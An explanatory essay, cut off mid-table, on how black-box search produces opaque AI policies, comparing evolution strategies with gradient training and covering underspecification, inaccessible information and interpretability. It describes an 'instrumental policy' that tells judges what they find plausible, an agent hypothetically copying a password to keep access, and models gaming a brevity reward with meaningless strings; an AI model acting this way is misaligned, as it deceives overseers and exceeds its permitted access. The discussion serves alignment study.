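# Policies found by black-box optimisation: why they are hard to understand and how their influence can exceed expectations

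## Policies, search and influence

Black-box optimisation, in the broad sense common in writing about AI, means building a system by scoring candidate versions of it and keeping what scores well, without working out how the system should do its job. For example, nobody knows how to write a program from first principles that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, because nobody can say exactly what distinguishes a grid of coloured dots that shows a cat from one that shows a dog. But with a computer and enough pictures that people have labelled, they can find a program that sorts new pictures correctly. They then have a working classifier and a record of its scores, but no explanation of how it works.

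Modern AI systems, including chatbots, come from the same kind of process on a far larger scale. How well anyone can understand such a system is a separate question from how much it can affect once people use it, because a system can be baffling but harmless, or well understood and very powerful.

### Search in place of design

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, divided the procedure into three steps in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020). The steps for cats and dogs are as follows.

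1. Define a *hypothesis space*, a range of policies broad enough that at least one of them probably does the job. A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. The classifier observes a picture, and all it ever does is output "cat" or "dog".
2. Set up an *evaluation procedure*, which measures how well any given policy meets the requirement. Here that means running the policy on the labelled pictures and counting the right answers.
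3. *Search* the hypothesis space for a policy that the evaluation procedure ranks highly.

In *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) describes a hypothesis space as a template with blanks in it. The formula y = ax + b, for example, is a template for predicting ice cream sales from temperature. Setting a to 24.578 and b to 3.87 gives one candidate, and different numbers give another. A neural network is a template with many more blanks, called weights. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer after layer. Cotra's small example network has ten weights, while the largest networks in regular use when she wrote had hundreds of billions. Each setting of the weights gives a candidate policy, so searching for a classifier means searching for a long list of numbers.

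The score can be a very simple thing by comparison. Write w for the whole list of weights and n for the number of labelled pictures, and the evaluation procedure might be

S(w) = (pictures that the policy with weights w labels correctly) / n.

The search returns some w for which S(w) is high. This score does not depend on how the network gets from picture to label, so two policies that produce the same labels in quite different ways get the same score.

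Flint finds black-box optimisation an odd way to make things, and outside computing it is. We would not expect a chopstick factory to have one department that makes sticks of assorted shapes and another that sends back only a score for each. The method is attractive because, for many problems, people can recognise a good solution much more easily than they can construct one.

Developers still choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the data it learns from, as the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. They do not usually choose the values of the weights, and to that extent they do not decide how the system solves the problem. Readers who replied to Flint questioned him about where this leaves the line between search and design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combines a network found by search with a look-ahead procedure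 that people designed. One reader asked whether, if that makes AlphaZero a hybrid, nearly every machine learning system is one too. Nearly all of them probably are, to some degree. A particular behaviour is best understood by looking at the part of the system that produces it, and in the cat and dog classifier almost all of the behaviour comes from the weights.

### Two senses of "black-box optimisation"

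Mathematicians use the term "black-box optimisation" in a narrower, *strict* sense, for search that uses scores and no gradients. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* covers problems in which a function is available only as the output of a black box or a simulation, with no information about its derivatives. For example, an engineer who tunes the shape of a wing with a flow simulator can get the drag for each shape she submits, but not the direction in which to bend the wing to reduce it. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) defines the task as minimising f(x) over a set of permitted points x, where f is a black box. The constraints that determine which points are permitted, g(x) = 0 and h(x) ≤ 0, are also "accessible only through evaluations".

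One could train a classifier to tell cats from dogs by starting with random weights, trying a handful of small random changes, keeping the one that raises the score most, and repeating. Cotra explains that hardly anyone uses this method on large networks because, with billions of weights, it would take too much computation to try enough random changes to find a good one. Developers use gradient descent instead. For each weight, the computer works out how the score would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. These partial derivatives make up the gradient, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the score. Cotra likens this to trying every possible direction at once.

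(The plain count of right answers will not do for this purpose. A tiny change in one weight usually flips no label at all, so the derivative of the count is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore use a smoother score, such as one based on the probability that the network gives to the correct label.)

Gradient descent is black-box optimisation in the loose sense, which covers any training that selects a policy by its behaviour and not by how it works. It is not black-box optimisation in the strict sense, because the training program has access to every weight and differentiates through every layer. Flint uses "black-box approach" in the loose sense, and in *Search versus design* (2020) he counts gradient updates as a form of search alongside cruder trial and error. This usage can annoy specialists in optimisation, but it is justified because gradients only specify which weights to raise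 or lower. A developer who reads every gradient of a training run will not find a statement of what any weight is for. From here on, the term has its loose sense unless marked "strict".

### Secrecy, complexity and two kinds of ignorance

A policy is *opaque* when people cannot state its workings well enough to predict its behaviour in new conditions. Sometimes this is only because someone is withholding information, which a court can order them to disclose. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes nH Predict, a tool the American insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long patients would need to recover and to generate recommendations on coverage. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the tool. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over internal documents, including policies, training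 materials and employees' performance records.

Complexity would still make a network hard to understand after a court ordered its disclosure. If the developers of a cat and dog classifier published every weight, readers still would not know what the classifier does with a fox. Zednik notes that developers typically have the weights of their own systems and are often the first to ask for further explanation. The weights interact in nonlinear ways, and the features that matter for the network's behaviour may not correspond to individual weights.

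Zednik also insists that opacity is relative to a person. He adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition that a system is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the facts one would cite to explain what it did. The relevant facts depend on who is asking. With a program that assesses loan applications, the bank teller needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on, while the engineer needs to know about the internal variables that turn the inputs into the output. So the program might be transparent enough for the teller but opaque to the engineer who has to repair it.

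Critics suspect the AI industry of benefiting from confusion between the two sources of opacity. *When the Black Box Problem Becomes the Default Message* relays the charge that companies keep the public vague about which uncertainties nobody could resolve and which could be resolved with enough money and attention, while withholding unpublished research and internal monitoring logs. *The Black Box Myth*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that people do know how language models work, since the models associate words in a vast mathematical space, and that "black box" refers only to the scale and complexity of the weights. This is a fair correction to talk of hidden minds, but the models are still opaque in the sense used here, because knowing how networks operate in general does not tell anyone what a particular network will do in untested conditions. The article itself grants that how specific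 correlations arise from the training data remains opaque.

That last concession concerns how a policy came to be, which is a separate question from what it computes. Suppose the classifier gets most of its pictures right because the dogs in the training set were mostly outdoors and the cats mostly on sofas. Someone who does not know this does not know *what* the policy computes, and will be surprised when it labels a dog on a sofa as a cat. Someone might discover it by experiment and still not know *how* training produced it, including which pictures pushed the weights that way and whether the same pictures in another order would have done so too. Conversely, a laboratory can keep a complete log of every weight update and still be unable to say what the final weights compute.

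In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* (2026), Jinyeong Gim uses a version of this distinction that Boge introduced in 2022 as h-opacity (for *how*) and w-opacity (for *what*). Gim argues that many existing methods for explaining AI systems leave w-opacity largely unresolved, and that strong trust based on explanation requires access to the learned structures that produce the output, not just a record of reliable predictions.

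Flint has a thought experiment that shows why a good record may not be enough. In a world with machine learning but without Newton, people train a network that successfully predicts the positions of the planets many days ahead. Flint presumes that the network must in some sense have discovered Newtonian mechanics, as the most compact way to make the predictions, though nobody could read the laws off its weights. One of his readers doubted even that, since people in antiquity predicted positions in the sky without Newton's laws. The reader's objection is fair, and it makes the difficulty worse. A network that had found the law of gravity and one that had found an elaborate scheme of circles could score equally well on the familiar planets, yet their predictions might differ for a newly discovered comet. People would have to know what the network computes, and not just its score, to tell which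 of the two they had.

### Having influence and seeking it

The *influence* of a policy is how much the state of the world outside the system depends on what the policy does. To judge it informally, one can imagine a slightly different policy and ask what else would change. Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) similarly counts a system as powerful if small changes to it would have disproportionately large effects on the future of life on the planet. Researchers have also proposed formal measures, which are discussed later with the question of whether search favours policies that seek influence.

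A thermostat has a little influence, because it almost completely determines the temperature of one room but affects hardly anything else. A search engine has much more, because a small change in how it ranks pages alters what very many people read and buy. Flint cites Google's search engine as a system with some power, and adds that it depends on many people to maintain the software, data centres and electricity supply. His example of a machine with no power of its own is the Curiosity rover on Mars, which can perform a few basic functions without human help but affects the future only through the people who collect and share its data.

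The influence of an agent with network access is harder to determine. Such an agent is a language model that can run commands, send messages and use online services to carry out a task. Its policy can affect anything its passwords and permissions reach, as well as what other people and programs do in response. The same weights in a chat window with no tools could change only what a reader sees on the screen.

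A policy's influence also depends on what it is connected to and how people use its outputs. A cat and dog classifier in a photo album can at worst misfile a picture. If it is connected to an automatic door, it determines which animals get into the house, even though its weights are the same and people understand them no better or worse. According to an investigation by the news outlet STAT, cited by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, managers set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the nH Predict algorithm's predictions. UnitedHealth described the product as a "care-support tool". The same software would have less influence if staff were free to ignore its forecasts.

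A policy is *influence-seeking* when it acts to gain or keep influence. None of the examples above involves such a policy, and the search engine's reach is not evidence that it seeks influence. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do, its purpose, from what it optimises for, its goal, if it has one. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, because developers optimised it for something. Whether it has a goal depends on what happens inside it, and the paper reserves "optimizer" for a system that itself searches through possible outputs or plans. Developers optimised the cat and dog classifier for accuracy, but it may not have a goal.

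A system can pursue a goal without seeking influence. A thermostat, loosely speaking, aims at 20 degrees, but it does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it. An agent that copied a password, apparently to keep its access after its task ended, might be seeking influence. Its behaviour would need a closer look, though, because the copying might be a habit left over from training that serves no further purpose.

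Flint's own concern does not depend on systems seeking influence or pursuing any other particular goal. He argues that people who build powerful systems that run without human labour will gain power quickly, and that quick gains in human power have tended to raise the risk of catastrophe.

### The argument from powerful black boxes

Opacity and influence come together in an argument that AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, includes in its collection of arguments about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity as a whole. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, state it in four steps:

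1. So far, people have developed technology largely by understanding the mechanisms involved.
2. Developers make AI systems differently. They start from random systems and modify them again and again in the direction of the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms that the finished systems use.
3. Systems whose mechanisms people do not understand are more likely to produce undesired consequences than systems that people understand well.
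4. If such systems are powerful, the undesired consequences may be catastrophic in scale.

The process in the second step, including the random starting weights, is search in the loose sense. Grace and colleagues give two counterarguments. The first, which bears on the claim about history, is that drug development also seems to manage with trial and error. The second is that the argument includes no estimate of how large the risk is.

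The argument's claims need different kinds of evidence. A good test of the claim that poorly understood systems go wrong more often would compare systems that differ in how well people understand them but are otherwise alike, especially in power. The last step applies only if systems are powerful, and it gives no reason to expect that opaque policies will become powerful. Support for that expectation has to come from what search tends to produce or from what people do with a policy once they have it.

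## How search picks a policy without explaining it

The policies that search tends to produce depend partly on what information reaches the weights during the search. Evolution strategies show this clearly because they are black-box optimisation in the strict sense, meaning the program that changes the weights receives scores but no derivatives. The 1960s version compared one parent with one altered copy and kept the better one. Current versions combine many copies, and since 2025 researchers have used them on language models with billions of weights.

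### One step of an evolution strategy

Write θ for the current list of weights. One step goes as follows.

1. Make n copies of the network. In copy i, add a small random number to every weight. The list of random numbers for that copy is σε_i, where ε_i comes from a standard bell curve and σ sets how large the changes are.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score, F_i.
3. Move the weights towards the changes that went with high scores, then discard the copies:

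θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ F_i ε_i

Here α sets how far the weights move. The program then repeats the whole procedure from the new θ.

Suppose the cat and dog classifier had only one weight, currently 1.50, and we tested two altered copies with σ = 0.1. Raising the weight by 0.1 (ε = +1) gives a score of 0.62, and lowering it by 0.1 (ε = −1) gives 0.58. Multiplying each score by its ε and adding the results gives 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives an estimated slope of 0.2. With α = 0.05, the weight goes up by 0.01, to 1.51.

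The step doesn't show why the first copy did better. The larger weight may have made the classifier respond more strongly to whiskers or to sofas, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

With more than one weight, it is harder to explain why any of them moved, because each copy changes all the weights at once and receives a single score. A weight that has no effect on the task will still move if it happened to go up in a copy that did well for some other reason. These chance movements average out over many copies, which is why the method works, but in any particular step a given weight may have moved by chance.

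### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent gets its slopes by calculation, working backwards from the score through the layers with the chain rule. Suppose that near 1.50 the classifier's score follows the curve

S(1.50 + δ) = 0.70 + 0.2δ − 10δ².

Both copies in the example lie on this curve (at δ = 0.1, the curve gives 0.70 + 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.62). The curve's derivative at δ = 0 is exactly 0.2, so gradient descent with the same α also moves the weight to 1.51.

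The derivatives depend on every multiplication inside the network and supply far more information than scores do. They give an exact slope for each weight, and for each picture separately if the developer wants it. According to *EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), gradient training needs memory three to eight times the size of the model, and two to three times as much computation as running the network. A slope of 0.2 is still only the net effect of all the paths from one weight to the output, and it does not separate the paths that respond to whiskers from those that respond to sofas.

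The two methods can also produce similar updates. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, for a broad class of objectives, the evolution-strategy update approaches the gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the perturbations shrink fast enough. The methods then differ much more in computation and noise than in the direction of their updates.

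### Language models tuned by scores alone

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used evolution strategies to tune all the weights of language models with up to 14 billion weights. They used 30 copies of the model per step, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. Until recently, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies would not work on large language models.

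The usual method for this kind of tuning is reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and gradient descent makes the better answers more probable. PPO and GRPO are two standard algorithms. The randomness there is in the choice of words, whereas an evolution strategy puts it in the weights and has each copy give its single most probable answer, word by word. Qiu and colleagues also rescaled the scores in each step to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (With only two copies, this would discard the size of the gap entirely. Scores of 0.62 and 0.58 would produce the same step as 0.9 and 0.1.)

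Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They used the same settings for every evolution-strategy run but tuned them separately for each of five reinforcement-learning set-ups. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with the best reinforcement-learning set-up in the third column.

| Model (B = billion weights) | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
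|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

On standard mathematics tests, a 7B model tuned this way performed about as well as published models trained by reinforcement learning. A 14B model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, rose from 0.2% to 29.5%.

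An independent group at Berkeley did not reproduce the advantage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same evolution strategy with GRPO using two small models on four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the gap as three to four percentage points, which fits most of their results but not Countdown with the 1B Llama model, where GRPO reached 37.6% and the evolution strategy 15.2%. Qiu and colleagues' evolution-strategy score for the same model was similar (16.8%), but their best reinforcement-learning score was 14.9%. So for this model, at least, the two groups' results differ mostly in how well reinforcement learning worked.

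Later results for the methods are also close. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.07% for a plain evolution strategy averaged over five models, 73.26% for GRPO and 73.53% for its own improved evolution strategy. Scores alone therefore seem to be enough to tune a language model about as well as reinforcement learning does on tasks with checkable answers. It is much less certain that they do it better.

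All of these experiments start from a model that gradient descent has already trained on a lot of text. Training from scratch by scores is harder, and there is less evidence that it works. Sarkar and colleagues trained a low-precision language model from random weights with populations of up to 1,048,576, and it reached a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte. A conventional network trained by gradient descent reached 3.58, but the two networks had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the training method. A shortcut for generating the copies made such large populations practical. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the program draws two thin matrices A and B and perturbs the weights by their product, so it stores (m + n)r numbers instead of mn, where r can be as small as 1. With r = 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.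 Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance, under a simplified model of the score.

Liu and colleagues claim to have pretrained models of up to 32 billion weights with just 30 copies. Their evidence is that the training loss fell steadily on at most 10,000 lines from novels. They report no task performance, so it is unclear whether the result was a usable language model.

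### When every copy is worse than the parent

Qiu and colleagues left open why 30 copies are enough to steer billions of weights. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, Cognizant AI Lab, tuned 7B models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles and also scored the parent at each step. Partway through training, the fraction of copies that beat the parent fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with a network of 60,000 weights that learned to read handwritten digits. The method's success therefore cannot be fully explained by good policies being common near a pretrained model, so that a few of any 30 random copies are improvements and the method moves towards those.

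In the one-weight example above, the parent at 1.50 scores 0.70, better than either copy, but the update still improves on it. The update uses only the difference between the copies' scores, not the parent's score, and its short step to 1.51 gives 0.70 + 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.701. The copies score worse because they are far enough from the parent for the −10δ² term to dominate. That term lowers both scores by the same amount, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

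Something similar seems to happen with billions of weights. Random perturbations in so many dimensions have almost exactly the same length, so distance alone lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, and the remaining differences reflect direction. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 directions at a range of distances. In most cases the scores at long and short distances were positively correlated, even where every long-distance copy was worse than the parent. They also tried smaller perturbations, which produced some copies better than the parent but made training much slower. The effect was strongest when they scored every copy on the same full set of 800 problems, and weaker with small batches, where a copy can beat the parent by luck.

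The program keeps none of the candidates it has scored, which doesn't fit the ordinary picture of search as trying candidates and keeping the good ones. In another test, Dailey and colleagues took only the best of the 30 copies and moved a short way in its direction. This also worked, but clearly less well than using the weighted average of all 30.

Someone who inspected the weight changes one by one would mostly see noise, because most of the movement is accidental. In Dailey and colleagues' simplest model, where the score changes linearly with the weights, an average step moves the weights a distance α along the gradient and about α√((d − 1)/n) at right angles to it, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of copies. For 1.5 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 7,000 times as long as the useful movement. Real score landscapes are not linear, but Abdi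 and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. After 500 steps on Countdown, their 1.5B model had moved about a thousand times as far from its starting weights under the evolution strategy as under GRPO.

### Thompson's circuit

A search can find solutions that depend on things its designer never considered. The classic case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved on a physical chip and described in 1996. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson wanted the circuit to give one steady output voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. He let the search use a 10-by-10 corner of the grid and gave it no clock, which an engineer would normally want for timing the signal.

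The search kept a population of 50 configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each configuration onto the real chip and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. After several thousand generations, the search found a circuit that distinguished the two tones.

Thompson then tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs one at a time. Some cells affected performance even though no path in the wiring led from them to the output. They presumably acted through physical effects that digital design deliberately ignores, such as electromagnetic coupling or small effects on the power supply. The circuit did worse when he loaded the same configuration onto a different part of the chip, and it worked properly only within a temperature range of about ten degrees.

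Thompson had all 1,800 bits of the configuration, but the circuit was still hard to understand because its diagram left out part of what made it work. He had run the search on one chip in one laboratory, where a circuit that relied on the quirks of that chip could score as high as one that would work anywhere.

A neural network that runs as ordinary software has few opportunities to exploit stray voltages, but it can exploit any regularity in its training data, including ones its developers have not noticed, such as the sofas.

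### Equal scores and different policies

A training procedure is *underspecified* when many policies in its hypothesis space get about the same high score but behave differently in use. Details such as the random starting weights and the order of the data, rather than the score, then determine which of these policies the search returns.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named the problem and gave its best-known demonstration in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. On ordinary test pictures, all 50 got about 76% right, with a standard deviation of around 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to more than 2 points. They saw the same pattern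 in a medical system that looks for signs of eye disease in photographs of the retina. Models that scored almost the same on the usual test set scored differently on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training.

Those models date from 2020 and were much smaller than current ones, and most were built for a single task. Recent work on tuning language models shows that the problem persists. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, the evolution strategy nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps. They continued training while testing the model on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion that did not count towards the training score. Countdown performance hardly changed, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. The training score therefore barely distinguished between models from different points in the same run, even though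 some had lost an ability that others still had. GRPO models stayed stable on both tests.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can earn similar rewards while changing the model by very different amounts. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7B model for short answers and trained it four times with GRPO on the same settings. In one such group of runs, the final reward averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.038. The KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers had changed, averaged 1.591 with a standard deviation of 0.811.

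In the same experiment, GRPO runs with little or no penalty for departing from the original model scored about 0.87, and some of their answers were short strings of meaningless symbols. An evolution strategy that produced no such strings scored 0.889. The reward measured only brevity, so it did not penalise meaningless answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies are less prone to this problem because they favour weights that still score well after small changes, and such changes tend to break a trick. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one reward.

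Developers can respond to underspecification by adding tests. If they had also scored the classifiers on pixelated pictures, the search would have had to find policies that handle such pictures. But each added test narrows the choice of policies only in the conditions it covers.

### Information that outputs cannot confirm

Tests of this kind cannot reveal some information. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a piece of information *accessible* if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also supply it. For example, Alice's next words are accessible because people can wait to hear them. Her thoughts may be *inaccessible*, even if a model represents them in some detail to predict what she will say.

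Flint's network that predicts the planets, in a world without Newton, illustrates the difficulty. The positions are accessible, because astronomers can look at the sky. Suppose people now want the network to state the underlying law as well. They cannot compare its answer with the law of gravity, which nobody knows, so they train it on a score such as

score = accuracy of the predicted positions + how plausible the judges find the explanation.

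Suppose two policies predict the positions equally well, but one describes the regularity it uses, while the other gives whatever explanation the judges will find most plausible. The second scores at least as high on every question, and higher wherever the truth sounds wrong to the judges. This could realistically happen with gravity, which Leibniz rejected as an occult quality. Adding questions with known answers does not distinguish the policies, because the true answer earns the most reward on those questions and both policies give it.

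Christiano calls the second policy the instrumental policy. He allows that search may not find it. Working out the truth and then what the judges want to hear takes more computation than just reporting the truth, and training might be able to penalise the extra work. Judges could also demand consistent answers to many related questions, which would make false answers harder to invent. But he argues that a sufficiently capable model could pass these checks too, and then the score would give developers little control over which policy they got.

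The information people most want about a model may itself be inaccessible. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explainer written under the guidance of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, applies Christiano's idea to how AI models make decisions and warns that the internal information needed to assess them may be hard to extract by default.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) made some progress on a modest version of the problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They used an evolution strategy to train models to report whether they know the answer to a trivia question. They asked each question in one conversation, and in a separate conversation asked the model whether it knew the answer. If they had rewarded only the match between the two, a model could have got full marks by answering everything wrongly and always claiming ignorance. They therefore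 gave two points for a correct answer that the model claimed to know, none for a wrong answer that it claimed to know, and one point whenever it said it did not know. Under this scoring, a model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

They also needed a measure that flattery of this sort could not inflate. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, answered 92.7% of the questions correctly and said that it knew the answer 96.3% of the time, so its self-reports matched its performance on 90.7% of questions. That sounds impressive until one notices that saying "yes" every time would have given 92.7%. Park and colleagues used the measure

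d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is how often the model claims knowledge when its answer is right, the false alarm rate is how often it does so when its answer is wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts each rate to a position on the bell curve. A model whose claims are unrelated to its performance gets 0. Gemini 3 Flash got 0.68. Training raised a 3B Qwen model from 0.29 to 1.02, and the improvement carried over to other languages and to invented facts that the model had learned separately.

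This is encouraging for the idea that honest reporting can transfer to new questions. But the researchers had the correct answer to every question in training and testing, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about questions whose answers nobody can check.

### What full access to the weights is worth

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the description of AI training as a blind search over black boxes. They point out that developers can read and change every weight of a network, which nobody can do with the connections in a human brain. Gradient descent adjusts those weights directly. If part of a network encoded a secret plan that did nothing for the score, they argue, gradient descent would tend to dismantle it and repurpose its weights to improve the score.

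They are right that this is much more control than the term "black box" suggests. But a gradient is the derivative of the score, so it works against hidden machinery only to the extent that the machinery lowers the score. It will remove a component that wastes capacity, but not the sofa detector, which raises the score on the training pictures, or whatever the instrumental policy uses to predict its judges. If two policies both have the highest possible training score, the gradient is zero at both and does not push the weights from one to the other.

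One reason to think that training does not pick at random among high-scoring policies is that it favours simple ones. Chris Mingard and colleagues have studied this with small networks that take a few yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. With seven inputs there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and nearly all of them are patternless. If every function were equally likely, a network that had fitted its training examples would do no better than guessing on the remaining inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) shows that ordinary networks are biased towards simple functions strongly enough to offset the far greater number of complex ones. This bias helps explain why trained networks work on new data.

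Blind search seems to share gradient descent's bias towards simple functions. An earlier paper by Mingard and colleagues, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), compared how often gradient training arrives at a given function with how often one would get it by drawing random weights until some fitted the training data. The two frequencies were closely correlated. Most of the bias therefore seems to come from the architecture, in which many more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complex one.

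The simplest policy is also not always the one people want. Checking for a sofa may well be a simpler rule than any description of a cat. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers presumably had the same bias towards simplicity, and they still differed from one seed to the next. Christiano suspects that the instrumental policy may have a shorter description than the honest one, because it can reuse what the model has learned and only needs to add "say what will score best". The honest policy has to translate the model's internal knowledge into words. Nobody has measured which policy is simpler for a large network.

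People who cannot interpret a model's weights can still make use of access to them. They can copy the model, run it on any input, restore an earlier version, train it further, and measure how its weights change. Abdi and colleagues found that about 95% of the weights in their GRPO model had moved by less than a millionth, while the evolution strategy had altered weights throughout the network. This difference, and the distance the weights had moved, were a reasonable warning that the model trained with the evolution strategy might have lost some abilities. The researchers had to run a sentence-completion test to learn that it had become worse at completing sentences.

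Steering a network also depends on observing its behaviour. A developer can retrain a network to stop labelling dogs on sofas as cats, but only after someone notices that it does so. Even when researchers find the relevant weights, they may not know what those weights do. Park and colleagues traced their models' better self-reports to a sparse set of large weight changes, and suggest that these may belong to a specialised subnetwork. They could not say what the model now computes when it reports that it knows an answer.

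## Why the finished policy is hard to understand

Engineers can usually say what the parts of their products do, because they had to know this to build them. A mechanic who finds an unfamiliar hose in a car can look up what flows through it and where it goes, but a trained network has no manual that explains its parts. Flint's *Search versus design* attributes this difference to how people make cars and networks.

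### Building and dividing

Flint describes design as a loop with two phases. In *construction*, a designer combines materials she already understands until she has something that works. In *factorisation*, she divides the result into parts that each have a short, accurate description. For example, a programmer may start with one long function that sends a server a request to create a project, keeps checking whether the project is ready, and handles errors. Once it works, he moves the checking into its own function, described as "wait until the job finishes or time runs out". He can then use that function without remembering how it works.

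Flint calls such a description a *helpful story*, and a part together with its story an *abstraction layer*. A story is accurate enough if someone who treats the part as though it were that simple will not be harmed or surprised. A *comprehensible* artifact has a helpful story and consists of comprehensible parts, with only a limited amount of glue between them. A car meets this standard, but a tree does not, although people have studied trees for centuries. The cat and dog classifier has a helpful story as a whole, since anyone can use it knowing only that a picture goes in and a label comes out, though the dogs on sofas show that even this story is not quite accurate. There are no helpful stories for the parts inside the classifier.

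On Flint's account, search constructs a policy without factorising it into parts that people could describe. Gradient descent changes the weights and measures the result, which works equally well whether or not the network has such parts. Flint argues that tidy networks, which do have them, are also very rare among possible networks, just as most valid Python programs are too tangled for any software company to accept. Even if training began with a tidy network, the next update would probably make it less tidy.

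This last argument is weaker than it looks, because search does not pick all possible policies with equal probability. Nearly all the functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiments were patternless too, but training still favoured simple ones. Flint notes that natural selection has produced organs, perhaps because a genome can hold only a limited amount of information. He also discusses Chris Olah's work on image classifiers, in which researchers found circle detectors built from curve detectors, and dog-head detectors built from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. So search sometimes produces parts with helpful stories, but nothing in the process ensures this, and researchers have to find the parts and write the stories afterwards.

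Flint illustrates why the stories matter with a program for sorting whole numbers, in a setting where one wrong answer would kill many people. The person who needs it has never heard of a sorting algorithm and decides to train a neural network. The training conditions are nearly ideal, because she can generate unlimited examples, always knows the right answer, and knows exactly what inputs are possible. The network passes every test. Relying on it would still be reckless, because her tests included a longest list and a largest number, and she has no evidence that it works on longer lists or larger numbers.

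If a programmer writes a sorting program herself, a short argument can show that it works on lists she never tested. Suppose the program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already sorted. If the first k numbers are in order before a step, the first k + 1 are in order after it. A single number is always in order, so the program sorts lists of every length.

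Flint says that to trust the network to the same degree, he would study the operations in each layer, watch how each number passed through, and write pseudocode for larger and larger pieces until he had an algorithm he could check. He would be doing the factorisation that the search left out, which is difficult for several reasons.

### Several features in one neuron

Neurons are the natural parts to start with. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it, producing a single number for a given picture. A researcher can show the classifier thousands of pictures and note which ones give a particular neuron a high output. Often those pictures share no obvious feature, such as whiskers, that would suggest what the neuron detects.

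One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns, each spread across several neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes it as the hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger and less tangled one.

A classifier with two neurons can keep track of three features this way. Suppose each feature adds the following amounts to the neurons' outputs, which may be negative:

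| Feature in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 |
| Sofa | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Grass | −0.5 | −0.87 |

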